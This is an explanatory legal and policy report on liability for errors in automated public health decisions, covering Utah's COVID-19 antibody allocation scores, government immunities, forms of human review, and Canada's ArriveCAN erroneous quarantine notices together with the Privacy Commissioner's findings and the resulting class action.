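# Liability for errors in automated public health decisions, and whether the law should require human review

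## Automated public health decisions and the routes to liability

Public health agencies, health services and public insurers use software to decide who must quarantine, who receives a screening letter, who gets a scarce drug and whose care the state pays for. An automated public health decision is one that software makes or largely shapes, in a public health or publicly funded programme, and that affects a person's health, liberty or access to care. In some programmes the software's output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. In others, a decision-support system recommends, scores or sorts, and a person makes the formal decision. A decision that restricts someone or refuses them something is an adverse decision. If it is wrong, the person may want it reversed or may want compensation, and different branches of law deal with these two remedies.

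Much of this software is rule-based, not AI. It applies conditions that people wrote down in advance, such as an age limit or a list of points, and the same inputs always produce the same answer. A machine-learning system derives its rules from past data, often in a form that is hard to read. Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, writes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* (2026) that less than a decade ago health agencies relied mainly on rule-based algorithms, which were fairly easy to audit. Agencies have since added predictive systems and then generative ones.

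In the US federal government's inventories of its own AI uses, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 163 uses in 2023 and 271 in 2024. It listed 447 in 2025, more than any other federal agency, according to Government Executive (2026). The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, calculated that uses grew in the latest year by 148% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 87% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 78% at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) and 51% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. NIH went from 82 uses to 124 while losing more than 4,000 staff, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026).

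The think tank says that new reporting requirements may explain part of the rise, and many entries are not yet in use. At CMS, which runs the public insurance programmes, 40 entries were in pre-deployment and 16 were deployed. (Fierce Healthcare prints these numbers as percentages, but they are evidently counts, since NIH's add up to exactly 124.) An entry may also be a chatbot or a summarising tool that makes no decisions about people. A federal inventory also does not cover the systems that states, hospitals and private insurers run themselves.

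### Four kinds of decision

Some decisions restrict what a person can do. The standard example is a quarantine order, which can now come from an app, as when Canada's ArriveCAN wrongly told some travellers to quarantine. The traveller knows about the order at once, but it may expire before a court can hear a challenge.

Errors in screening invitations are harder to notice. A program picks people from a register, usually by age and the date of their last test, and sends them letters. Someone it skips gets no letter and so has no decision to contest. Any harm may surface years later, as a cancer that doctors find too late.

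Coverage decisions grant, refuse or end funding for care. For example, software may check whether a family still qualifies for Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and end its coverage if the data suggest that it does not. Hoffmann, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, attributes hundreds of thousands of improper disenrolments from 2023 onwards to programming errors, flawed data and weak oversight of rule-based systems of this kind.

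Allocation decisions determine who gets a scarce treatment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several US states and hospital groups rationed monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that could keep newly infected people out of hospital.

### The COVID-19 antibody scores

The FDA had authorised the antibodies for far more people than Utah's hospitals could treat. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and ethicists therefore wrote a simple rule-based score that could be added up on paper, set out in the Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Monoclonal Antibody Allocation Guidelines* (2021). Patients got half a point for each decade of age, two points each for diabetes, obesity and severe immune suppression, and one point for each other listed condition. Men got one extra point, and patients of non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity got two. To qualify, an unvaccinated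 adult needed 5 points and most vaccinated adults needed 8.5.

An unvaccinated 45-year-old white woman with asthma and high blood pressure, for example, would have scored 4.5 and not qualified. A white man with the same history would have qualified with 5.5, and a Hispanic woman with 6.5. The committee gave points for race and ethnicity because Utah data on more than 100,000 patients showed a higher risk of hospital admission in communities of color, even after controlling for age and other illnesses.

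*Simple scoring tool to estimate risk of hospitalization and mortality*, the study behind the score, found that a cut-off of 5 points identified 80.6% of the patients who later needed hospital care, while a cut-off of 8 identified 51.4%. Utah began with a cut-off above 8 and lowered it in June 2021 as capacity grew. So if a patient fell below the cut-off and then became seriously ill, there had not necessarily been an error. The state had chosen how many such cases it would accept when it set the cut-off, which is legally different from adding up a patient's points wrongly.

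Minnesota also gave two points for race, and SSM Health, a hospital group based in St. Louis, gave non-white patients seven of the 20 points they needed, according to WPR, Wisconsin's public broadcaster. Instead of using points, New York's guidance sorted patients into five risk groups and directed clinicians to count non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity as a risk factor.

In January 2022 America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, threatened to sue Utah and Minnesota. Minnesota dropped race from its score the same day, although the Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* reports that officials had already been planning revisions because supplies were short. Utah removed both race and sex from its score within days. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* (2022) reports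 that the state cited "legal concerns" without naming a law, and that on the same day it released figures showing a stronger link between race and hospital admission than before. Under the Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022), all three patients in the example would have scored 4.5, below the new threshold of 6.

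New York kept its guidance and faced two lawsuits. *Litigation Challenges Prioritization of Race or Ethnicity in Allocating COVID-19 Therapies* (Lytle, 2022) explains that the white plaintiffs relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that one of them also relied on two statutes that forbid discrimination in federally funded and health programmes. They asked for a declaration and an injunction (a court order to stop), not money. The state answered that there was no shortage, that the document was only guidance and that a clinician decided each case.

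Both suits failed before any court reached the question of discrimination. In *Roberts v. Bassett; Jacobson v. Bassett* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. None of them had caught COVID-19 during the shortage. The court listed nine things that would have to happen before the guidance could hurt them, including that a clinician would follow it and turn them down because of race. The order has no force as precedent. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Alito (2023), in *Roberts v. McDonald*, agreed with that outcome but wrote that New York's general appeal to social inequities "would not have sufficed" under existing case law. Only one other justice joined the statement, which is not binding.

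Threats of litigation therefore changed more policies than litigation did. America First Legal, by its own account, got Minnesota, Utah and New Mexico to change their policies, and it lost in court against the one state that refused. The letters could work because the rules were public, so an opponent could point to the exact line worth two points. Opponents would have had much less to point to if a model had learned a similar weighting from data.

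### Who can be answerable

Three parties may be liable for an automated decision. The first is the deploying body, which is the agency, insurer or health service that uses the system. The second is the individual official or clinician who signed the order or followed the system's score. The third is the software maker, which is the company or public body that built the system and is sometimes also the deploying body.

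Responsibility for an error can shift from one party to another depending on how much a person took part in the decision. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, argues in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that hospitals and clinicians may be more likely to be held liable when a tool keeps people in the loop, because a claimant can trace the error to how the person used it. Mello advises hospitals to negotiate liability terms in their licences, since developers often write disclaimers that shift liability to the user. New York similarly argued in its defence that if the doctor decides, whoever wrote the guidance has not refused anyone anything.

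### The routes

A person harmed by an adverse decision can take one or more of six legal routes. The details differ between countries, but the outlines are fairly similar.

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must show | What success yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | Public deploying body | The decision was unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair | The court quashes (cancels) the decision, usually without damages |
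| Negligence | Any of the three parties | Duty of care, breach, causation and damage | Damages |
| Constitutional or human-rights claim | Public body or official | Breach of a protected right, such as equal treatment or a fair procedure | Declaration or injunction, and in some cases damages |
| Breach of contract | Insurer or software maker | A contract, a broken term and a resulting loss | Damages, sometimes an order to perform |
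| Product liability | Software maker | A defect in a product, and an injury that it caused | Damages, often without proof of carelessness |
| Complaint to a regulator | Deploying body or software maker | Grounds for an investigation | Orders to change practice or fines, seldom compensation |

Judicial review suits someone who wants an order lifted. In the United States, the question is often whether an agency acted arbitrarily, and one successful challenge to a rule can help everyone the program treated the same way. But a court may decline to rule if the measure no longer affects anybody by the time it hears the case. New York made this argument about its guidance once the drugs were plentiful.

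People harmed by these decisions usually seek compensation by suing for negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (2023) describes such suits as a way to deter people from harming others and to compensate those they injure. Suppose a screening program skips a woman who later develops breast cancer. She must show that the health service owed her a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, for instance by not testing the software. She must also show that a timely scan would probably have found the cancer and changed the outcome. This last requirement, causation, is often the hardest to prove. Mello points out that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm.

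Claims about rights avoid some of that, since unequal treatment can itself be the injury, but the claimant must still link the injury to the right defendant. One New York plaintiff said that the guidance caused him daily worry because he was not automatically eligible. The Second Circuit said that the FDA's authorisation, not the state's guidance, had made him ineligible. Public health software often combines rules from several bodies, so a claimant can easily sue the wrong one.

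Patients usually cannot sue under the contract to supply the software, because the only parties to it are typically the software maker and the body that deploys it. Members of an insurance plan are in a better position, because the plan is itself a contract. Under product liability law, a patient can sue the software maker directly, though legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product.

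A complaint to a regulator costs little, and the complainant does not have to prove the case, but the regulator may not act on it. The National Health Law Program, a US advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that eligibility software from Deloitte had caused widespread wrongful terminations of Medicaid coverage in Texas. According to Hoffmann, the FTC has not acted.

### Immunities

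A claimant who can prove every element of a case may still lose, because governments have kept several protections for themselves and their staff. The broadest is policy immunity, which shields governments from negligence suits over policy choices but not over faults in carrying out a policy. Utah's choice of a cut-off looks like a policy choice, while a hospital clerk's failure to enter a patient's diabetes looks like a fault in carrying one out. Software makes the distinction harder to draw, because a programmer who turns a policy into code makes small choices that no minister or committee considered.

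The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US federal government for its employees' wrongs, but its discretionary-function exception bars suits over decisions that rest on social, economic or political policy. Congress did not want judges "second-guessing" those decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most state tort claims acts keep a similar immunity, according to the LSU Law Center's *Discretionary Acts*.

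A recent policing case shows how far the exception might extend when officials rely on a machine. In 2017 FBI agents followed a satellite navigation device to the wrong house near Atlanta, broke down the door and held a family at gunpoint. An appeals court dismissed the family's negligence claims because the agents had discretion over how to prepare for the raid. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) recounts that the Supreme Court revived the lawsuit in June 2025 but left open whether the exception covers such raids, and sent that question back to the lower court. Justice Sotomayor, joined by one colleague, doubted that it does, because she thinks the exception protects policy judgments and not every choice an employee makes. The same doubt would arise if a health official acted on a faulty output without checking it. If deciding how much to check counts as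 discretion, the injured person has no negligence claim against the federal government.

A separate exception in the Act, as published by GovInfo, excludes any claim for damages caused by a quarantine that the United States imposes. The LSU Law Center notes that this holds even if the quarantine proves unnecessary and costly. A traveller wrongly confined by a federal system could ask a court to lift the order but could not use the Act to recover lost wages.

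Individual US officials have qualified immunity from damages for breaching constitutional rights unless the right was already clearly established, so that a reasonable official would have known of it. With new technology, there is often no earlier case similar enough to meet this test. Qualified immunity does not stop a court from ordering an official to act differently. State agencies are largely immune from damages in federal court, and claimants commonly sue a senior official for a court order instead, as in both New York suits.

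For emergencies, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) lets the US health secretary declare those who make, distribute, recommend or give certain drugs, vaccines and devices immune from suits for damages. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022) lists "program planners" among those protected, including state governments that give policy guidance on how to use the products. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. A claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and must sue in a single federal court in Washington. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended the COVID-19 declaration to the end of 2029.

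The Act's immunity may not cover harm from allocation scores. Utah had a strong claim to protection, because the antibodies had emergency authorisation and the state's health department was plausibly a program planner. But the immunity covers losses causally linked to the administration or use of a product, and a patient denied the antibodies because of their score never received them. If a court extended the immunity to that patient's claim, the patient would be worse off than someone the drug had injured, because the federal fund that compensates people for serious injuries pays only where the product directly caused them.

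### Three forms of human review

A human-in-the-loop requirement means that a person must take part in a decision that software helps to make. Writers use "human in the loop" for at least three arrangements, which protect people to very different degrees.

Prior review takes place before anyone acts on an output, so an officer reads the traveller's file before the quarantine order goes out. Review on request takes place after the decision, if the affected person asks for it, so the traveller is already confined while waiting. Under general supervision, staff test the system and monitor its overall results, but don't examine individual cases before decisions take effect. They may notice, for example, that quarantine orders have doubled in a week. For a missed screening invitation, however, only general supervision is likely to find the error, because the woman cannot request a review of a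 letter she never knew was due, and an officer who checks each outgoing letter will not see one that was never sent.

Prior review can also be a formality. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. Data-protection law similarly defines a solely automated decision as one reached without meaningful human involvement, so a decision that a person merely signs still counts as solely automated. Utah's score was a mixed case. The guidelines required the clinician to calculate it and confirm the patient's conditions before ordering treatment, which could catch a factual mistake. They also let clinicians use the FDA's wider criteria but relied on hospitals to verify adherence to the score, so it is hard to tell how free a doctor was to depart from it.

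Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias will approve some of the errors the review was meant to catch.

Current US federal policy on AI relies on supervision and review on request. An agency must label an AI use high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It must then test the system in advance, monitor it, train its users and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that HHS had labeled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs. HHS had presumed 13 more were high-impact, then decided they were not. In the examples FedScoop describes, the stated reason was that the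 outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked whether that was a faithful reading of the definition or an "opportunistic" one. FedScoop could not tell from HHS's AI inventory whether any uses were misclassified, and HHS did not answer its questions.

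## ArriveCAN's mistaken quarantine orders in Canada

In June and July 2022, the Canadian government's ArriveCAN app sent about 10,200 fully vaccinated travellers instructions to quarantine. They were exempt, and border officers had treated them as such on arrival. ArriveCAN was a rule-based program, not AI. It collected travel and vaccination details from people entering Canada and determined whether each had to quarantine for 14 days.

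*Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives the fullest account of the error. It followed a complaint under the federal Privacy Act. The Commissioner investigates how federal bodies handle personal information. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) controlled the app and screened travellers at the border, and the Public Health Agency of Canada followed up with the people who had to quarantine.

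### How the error reached travellers

ArriveCAN stored its result for each traveller in a field called "quarantine_exempted". The program set this field to true if the traveller had valid proof of vaccination, had a medical exemption or was a child accompanied by a fully vaccinated adult. If the program never did this calculation, the field kept its default value of false.

On 28 June 2022 the CBSA released version 3.0 of the app. In the Apple version, if someone started the form, selected the travellers for the trip, saved it and finished it later, a defect made the app skip the calculation and store the form with the field still set to false. Travellers did not fill in this field themselves, so they had made no mistake to correct.

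Border officers then reviewed every submission at land crossings. At airports, they reviewed those that ArriveCAN had marked for quarantine or could not resolve, so the defect should have sent affected air passengers to an officer. But the officers worked in a separate program, the Contact Trace Desktop App, which ignored the "quarantine_exempted" field and assessed travellers separately. It correctly showed the affected travellers as fully vaccinated and exempt, and the officers did not tell them to quarantine.

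Once these travellers were in the country, ArriveCAN used the false value to send them automatic notifications and emails telling them to quarantine and report on their health, or risk fines of up to $5,000. People who did not respond could get a call from the Public Health Agency. Its callers would have believed the person had to quarantine, because the data they received included the same false value.

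The CBSA said it identified the defect on 14 July and fixed it on 20 July. Someone who entered Canada on the first day of the error could therefore have completed the full 14 days of quarantine before anyone identified the fault. The Public Health Agency emailed the affected travellers on 26 July, and again on 4 August, to say that they could ignore the notices. The error affected 0.5% of submissions in the period, which implies a total of about two million in a little over three weeks.

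### Why the officers' review made no difference

An officer examined each traveller's case before any ArriveCAN notice went out, which was a form of prior review. The officers reached the right answer, but their review did not prevent the mistaken quarantine notices. Automation bias was not the cause, because the officers never saw the app's conclusion and so could not have deferred to it.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada traced the failure to two design choices. The officers' program did not display the field, and ArriveCAN's record changed only if the officer changed something in that program. The Commissioner considered the second choice more critical. An officer who saw that a vaccinated traveller was "exempt" had no reason to change anything, so the false value remained in ArriveCAN's record after the review and triggered the notices.

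Under this arrangement, if ArriveCAN failed to recognise a genuine vaccination certificate, the officer would inspect the document and correct the file. But no one could see both programs' results, so the arrangement could not catch cases where the officers' program was right and ArriveCAN was wrong. Comparing the results automatically would probably have exposed the defect within a day, without extra work for the officers.

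### A duty of accuracy that covers generated data

The Commissioner's legal case rested on a general duty in section 6(2) of the Privacy Act. That section requires a federal institution to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information it uses for an administrative purpose is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. An "administrative purpose" means using the information in a decision-making process that directly affects the person it concerns.

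It was not obvious that this duty covered a value a program had produced by itself. The Commissioner relied on *Ewert v. Canada*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about the psychological and actuarial tests the federal prison service used to assess inmates. The prison statute contains a nearly identical accuracy duty, and the Court held that it applied to tools that analyse information and produce new information, not just to record keeping. Alberta's privacy commissioner had since applied *Ewert* to privacy legislation, in a 2021 case about the Edmonton police. On the federal Commissioner's reading, section 6(2) likewise covers data from automated, algorithmic, actuarial or statistical processes. A federal agency that generates a risk score or a yes-or-no flag about someone, and uses it to decide something about them, must therefore take reasonable steps to make sure it is accurate, whether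 the system uses a short list of rules or a machine-learning model.

The CBSA also argued that it had collected the information for the Public Health Agency's use, not its own. The Commissioner answered that two departments can each use the same information for their own decisions. ArriveCAN, which the CBSA controlled, had in effect decided to tell travellers to quarantine and to report them to the Public Health Agency for enforcement. These decisions were unintended and contradicted the CBSA's own officers, but they still directly affected people. An agency can thus make an administrative decision that none of its staff intended. If the Commissioner had accepted the CBSA's argument, each agency could have blamed the other, since the Public Health Agency had not set the value and the CBSA was not enforcing it.

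### The dispute over testing

The duty is to take reasonable steps, so an error alone does not prove a breach. The CBSA said it had run over 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 before release, and more than 2,700 regression tests, which check that an update has not broken features that used to work. It argued that no developer can find every error in advance and that "reasonableness cannot be equated to perfection". The emergency orders had changed on cycles of 30 or 60 days, and the agency had issued 177 releases on three platforms in two and a half years. The CBSA said this had "forced compromises" in its normal practice.

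The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada agreed that the CBSA did not have to meet a standard of perfection, but still found its testing inadequate. The CBSA had not shown that saving a form and returning to it was unusual. The Commissioner expected an agency to work out which wrong results would hurt people most and to test rigorously for those. Some latitude might have been reasonable early in the pandemic, but ArriveCAN was more than two years old when the defect appeared, and the CBSA did not point to any urgent rule change that had caused it.

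The agency had also foreseen this kind of error. Since at least 27 April 2022, two months before the release, its contact page had offered a form for people who got quarantine notifications despite qualifying as fully vaccinated at the border. This is probably the strongest evidence against the CBSA, and it makes the 1,800 test cases less impressive, because the number of tests matters less than whether any of them covers a failure the agency already had reason to fear. After the incident, the CBSA added 100 regression tests for the form's save feature alone, as well as automated testing, tests on the live app and more testers.

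### The "positive action" standard

The Commissioner's second criticism concerned human intervention. When a system relies on people to make final decisions that are important and adverse, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada expects an identifiable person to show clearly what they decided through a "positive action", such as selecting an option on a screen or signing a form. It also expects the agency to record the information that person relied on. Only the person's action should trigger the consequences, so that the software's suggestion can never cause an adverse result by default.

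With this design, an officer at the border would have had to select "must quarantine" before ArriveCAN could send a notice or report anyone to the Public Health Agency. No officer would have selected it for these 10,200 people. The defect would still have put a false value in the database, but that value would not have affected anyone.

Human review is often expensive because it needs more staff, but here officers were already reviewing the cases, and the CBSA would only have had to connect their decisions to the notices. Under this standard, if an officer forgets to record a decision, a person who should quarantine gets no notice, which shifts the risk of error from the traveller to the public. During a dangerous outbreak, a government might prefer to send notices by default.

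The standard also does not guarantee that the person thinks about the case. An official who clicks "confirm" on every recommendation has taken a positive action each time. The record of what they relied on might help an investigator notice this afterwards, but it would not prevent it. The standard addresses only the problem of a person formally deciding while the system acts on something else.

The standard is the Commissioner's view of what "all reasonable steps" should include for a high-impact decision, not a statutory rule. The CBSA disputed the finding.

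### Slow correction

Some travellers realised immediately that the notices were wrong, and the messages directed them to a contact page with a 24-hour phone line. Since May 2022, agents had been telling vaccinated callers who reported the error to ignore the notifications and explain their situation when an enforcement officer rang. This advice was correct, but it meant ignoring an official message that threatened a fine, and it reached only the people who called.

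The CBSA said it eventually found the defect through these complaints. It argued that routine monitoring would probably have missed an error in 0.5% of submissions, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted this argument. But the Commissioner thought that a significant and presumably growing number of people with the same complaint should have led to a fix in days, not weeks. The agency was, in effect, relying on requests for review to find its software errors, but it handled each call separately and did not look for a common cause.

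The Commissioner recommended that the CBSA correct the false values within six months. The agency refused in February 2023, saying that the border measures had ended, it no longer used the data, the system would delete the data after two years, and the travellers already knew about the error. The Commissioner was concerned that other officials might still rely on the records, for instance to issue fines or prosecute someone under the Quarantine Act. On 29 May 2023, the Commissioner therefore found the complaint well-founded and not resolved. The next day, when the Commissioner's report went to Parliament, the CBSA said that it had corrected the data.

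The complaint led to a public finding and, ten months after the fix, a corrected database, but no compensation. The CBSA's refusal in February shows that the Commissioner could do little to compel an agency that disagreed.

### Canada's directive and the level 2 rating

Canada already had a rule about when a human must decide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019 and binds most federal departments. It applies to any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker and expressly includes rule-based systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. Using simple software or having officers work alongside it would therefore not exempt ArriveCAN from the directive.

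Before putting a system into use, a department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the department's efforts to reduce it. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards. In the 2023 version of the directive, the levels worked as follows.

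| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Must a human make the final decision? | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | No | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | No | No special approval |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | Yes | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Yes | The Treasury Board |

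At levels III and IV, a person must also intervene at specific points in the process. Levels II and III require review by at least one outside or specialist expert, and level IV requires two.

The Public Health Agency completed the assessment for ArriveCAN in October 2021, which placed the app at level 2. In the part of its reasoning quoted by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the agency accepted that decisions about entry and quarantine could have a real impact but considered the app's own outputs reversible and brief. For example, if ArriveCAN failed to recognise a vaccination certificate, a border officer would inspect it by hand and decide.

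This reasoning was circular. The officers' presence helped keep the rating at level 2, where the directive does not require a human to make the final decision. The department therefore got credit for a safeguard that the directive then did not require. The assessment also did not establish whether the officer's decision controlled what the app did next. The example covers only the border, although the harm came from the messages sent afterward.

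A higher rating might not have helped much. Officers formally decided each case, so the CBSA could have claimed to meet the level III rule as well. Requiring a human to make the final decision does not by itself ensure that the software carries out that decision. The positive-action standard adds that requirement. The scale may also suit quarantine badly. Two weeks of confinement points towards level II because it is short-term and ends by itself, even though the lost time cannot be recovered.

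The government has since amended the directive, on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments made systems more transparent, gave senior officials more responsibility and strengthened testing and monitoring. None of the main improvements it lists concerns who makes the final decision. Some earlier proposals would have addressed problems seen in ArriveCAN. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November draft, added accuracy to the required pre-launch tests, where the earlier text had mentioned bias and other unfair factors. It would also have required departments to log complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these logs to find and fix faults. In ArriveCAN's case, a log of complaints could have exposed the pattern early, but a log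 of overrides would have shown nothing because the officers did not know there was anything to override.

The 2023 version of the directive referred to measures that the Treasury Board could choose under the Financial Administration Act if the directive was breached. It had no scheme to compensate people harmed by a system, so travellers had to go to court for compensation.

### *Sabbag v. Canada*

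The travellers' main attempt to get compensation is a proposed class action in the Federal Court, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In *Statement of Claim*, Sabbag and Rossner (2024) seek damages for anyone the government wrongly told to isolate while ArriveCAN was mandatory, from 21 November 2020 to 1 October 2022. The class would include people who used the app and people who tried to but failed.

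The June defect did not affect the two men who started the case. By their account, they drove from Quebec to Lake Placid, New York, on 17 May 2022, six weeks before version 3.0 came out. The following evening, neither could open ArriveCAN, one on an Android phone and the other on an iPhone. At the border they explained the problem and offered their proof of vaccination, but the officer told them to quarantine because they had not submitted their details electronically. A manager said staff had instructions to do this without exception. A quarantine officer at the Public Health Agency then told them they could not leave quarantine until their first COVID-19 test results arrived, which took three or four days for one of them and a week for the other. Sabbag says he had to cancel a work trip and could not see his two-year-old daughter. Rossner says he lost $460.11 on a hotel booked for his fiftieth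 wedding anniversary.

No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, human review failed differently than in the June cases, where the officers made the right decision but it had no effect on the software. In May, the officers could see the men's documents but apparently did not think they had the authority to act on them. Such authority is one requirement of meaningful human involvement. Another couple in the claim, who also could not load the app, drove back into the United States and tried a different crossing, where an officer accepted their papers.

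Sabbag and Rossner cite the June defect as an example of the app's failings. They describe a vaccinated couple from Burlington, Ontario, who received quarantine notices after a trip to Chicago. The wife began to quarantine because she feared the fine. The claim alleges negligence in designing, testing and supervising the app, breach of fiduciary duty, and breach of sections 7 and 9 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 7 protects liberty and security of the person, and section 9 forbids arbitrary detention. The defendant is the Attorney General, on behalf of the federal government, which is liable for the faults of its staff and agencies. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to identify the programmer who made the mistake or which of the two agencies was to blame.

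The plaintiffs' evidence of carelessness comes largely from the Auditor General of Canada's 2024 report on ArriveCAN. For the period from April 2020 to February 2022, the auditors found no documented approvals confirming that new versions met all their requirements before release. The plaintiffs also say that the government did not complete user testing for at least 12 of the app's 25 major releases. In its reply to the auditors, the CBSA conceded that its "testing documentation was insufficient", and the plaintiffs treat this as an admission of negligent design. That seems a stretch, because poor records don't show that the testing itself was poor. The period covered by the auditors' finding about approvals also ended four months before version 3.0. The Commissioner's findings on that version are more specific and probably more useful to the travellers it affected.

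The case has moved slowly. A class action can go ahead only if a judge certifies it, which requires, among other things, that the members' claims raise common questions. In January 2025 the court refused to schedule the government's motion to strike out the claim for hearing before the certification motion. The two sides then agreed on a timetable for both motions and finished cross-examining witnesses in December 2025. By then the case had four named plaintiffs.

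The plaintiffs also tried to add almost 7,500 pages of new material, mostly government records obtained through access-to-information requests. Associate Judge Trent Horne refused to allow this in the Federal Court's *Order and Reasons* (2026), dated 16 February. The plaintiffs said the records showed internal awareness of the app's problems, but they cited specific pages only in their reply, which the judge disregarded as unfair to the government. They had also known the access requests were pending when they agreed to the deadline for evidence. The ruling did not address whether the government was at fault, and it left both certification and the motion to strike undecided, four years after the quarantines and two years after the claim.

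The differences between the complaints could make certification harder. People who could not open the app in May and people who received false notices in July were affected by different faults, and officials treated them differently. The government may argue that their claims have too little in common. The plaintiffs will probably answer that both groups depended on the same poorly tested app, which the law required them to use.

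### A software fault or a policy choice

Another class action shows what Sabbag and Rossner need to avoid. Two people who had been hospitalized with COVID-19, and the estate of a man who died of it, sought $100 million from the federal government for its handling of the early pandemic. They complained about masks, protective equipment, disease surveillance and the government's failure to follow its own pandemic plan. They also complained that the government did not make ArriveCAN mandatory until November 2020, whereas Sabbag and Rossner complain that it imposed an app that did not work.

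In *Perron v. Canada* (Federal Court, *Judgment and Reasons*, 2025), the same Judge Horne struck out the claim without letting the plaintiffs amend it. The judge held that none of the four health statutes they cited created a duty to protect particular individuals from disease. The Quarantine Act, for instance, gives the government powers but does not oblige it to use them. The judge also held that the claim was not justiciable, meaning not suitable for a court to decide. It attacked "multiple actions and policy choices spanning decades", and a judge had no legal standard for deciding whether the government had balanced medical, economic and social priorities correctly.

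The plaintiffs relied on the Charter rather than negligence, but the judge called the case "essentially a negligence action, styled as a Charter claim". Although the court did not mention policy immunity by name, its reasoning has much the same effect.

Judge Horne contrasted the $100 million claim with *Spencer v. Canada*, an earlier and unsuccessful challenge to quarantine in designated facilities, which at least concerned a discrete part of the pandemic response. ArriveCAN is also a discrete part, and a judge would not have to weigh the economy against public health to find that the June defect had left a field at the wrong value. The government's policy exempted fully vaccinated travellers from quarantine, and the software failed to carry it out.

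The government's best reply may be that limited testing was itself a policy decision. If senior officials chose to release updates quickly with less testing because the emergency rules kept changing, they could present this as a choice about priorities and resources. The CBSA's remark to the Commissioner about forced compromises gives this argument some support. However, the Commissioner found no urgent policy change behind version 3.0, so the argument is harder to apply to the June defect than to a release in the first weeks of the pandemic.

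The first plaintiffs may be in a weaker position here than the June travellers. Their phones failed, but they had to quarantine because the cabinet required travellers to submit their information electronically. However, the emergency order allowed the health minister to exempt classes of people who could not use the app for reasons such as a service disruption. If the minister had made an exemption that covered these plaintiffs, and border staff ignored it, the fault would lie in carrying out the policy.

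*Perron* shows that the travellers would face further difficulties even if no immunity applied. Breach of a statutory duty is not in itself negligence in Canadian law. The Commissioner's finding that the CBSA broke the Privacy Act may therefore help to show carelessness, but the travellers must still prove that the government owed them a duty of care, and prove what they lost.

Section 7 of the Charter allows the state to limit someone's liberty unless the limit violates the principles of fundamental justice, for example by being arbitrary. The Federal Court held that a measure is not arbitrary if it has some link to its purpose, even if the government could have done better. It cited *Ewert* for the point that an unsound practice is not necessarily arbitrary. In *Ewert* itself, the prisoner won on the duty of accuracy but lost on section 7, so the precedent that helped the Commissioner could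 hurt the class action. The June travellers can answer that quarantining people whom the rules exempted served no purpose. The government might then say that the notices had no legal force and so did not confine anyone. The court would have to decide whether a person who stays at home because an official message threatens a $5,000 fine has lost their liberty.

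## Quarantine orders from phone-location data in Israel

Between July and early December 2020, Israel's Ministry of Health texted 878,048 people to say that they had been close to someone with COVID-19 and had to quarantine. The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, identified them with phone-tracking technology that it normally used against militants. No official routinely checked a case before the message went out, whereas in Canada border officers had at least examined the travellers whom ArriveCAN later notified by mistake.

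### From a phone match to a quarantine order

In the Supreme Court of Israel's 2021 ruling *בג"ץ 6732/20*, Justice Isaac Amit described the process. When someone tested positive, the ministry gave that person's details to the Shin Bet. The agency traced the person's movements over the previous 14 days, identified people who had been close by, and sent their details to the ministry, which texted them. Nobody had to install an app or agree to take part.

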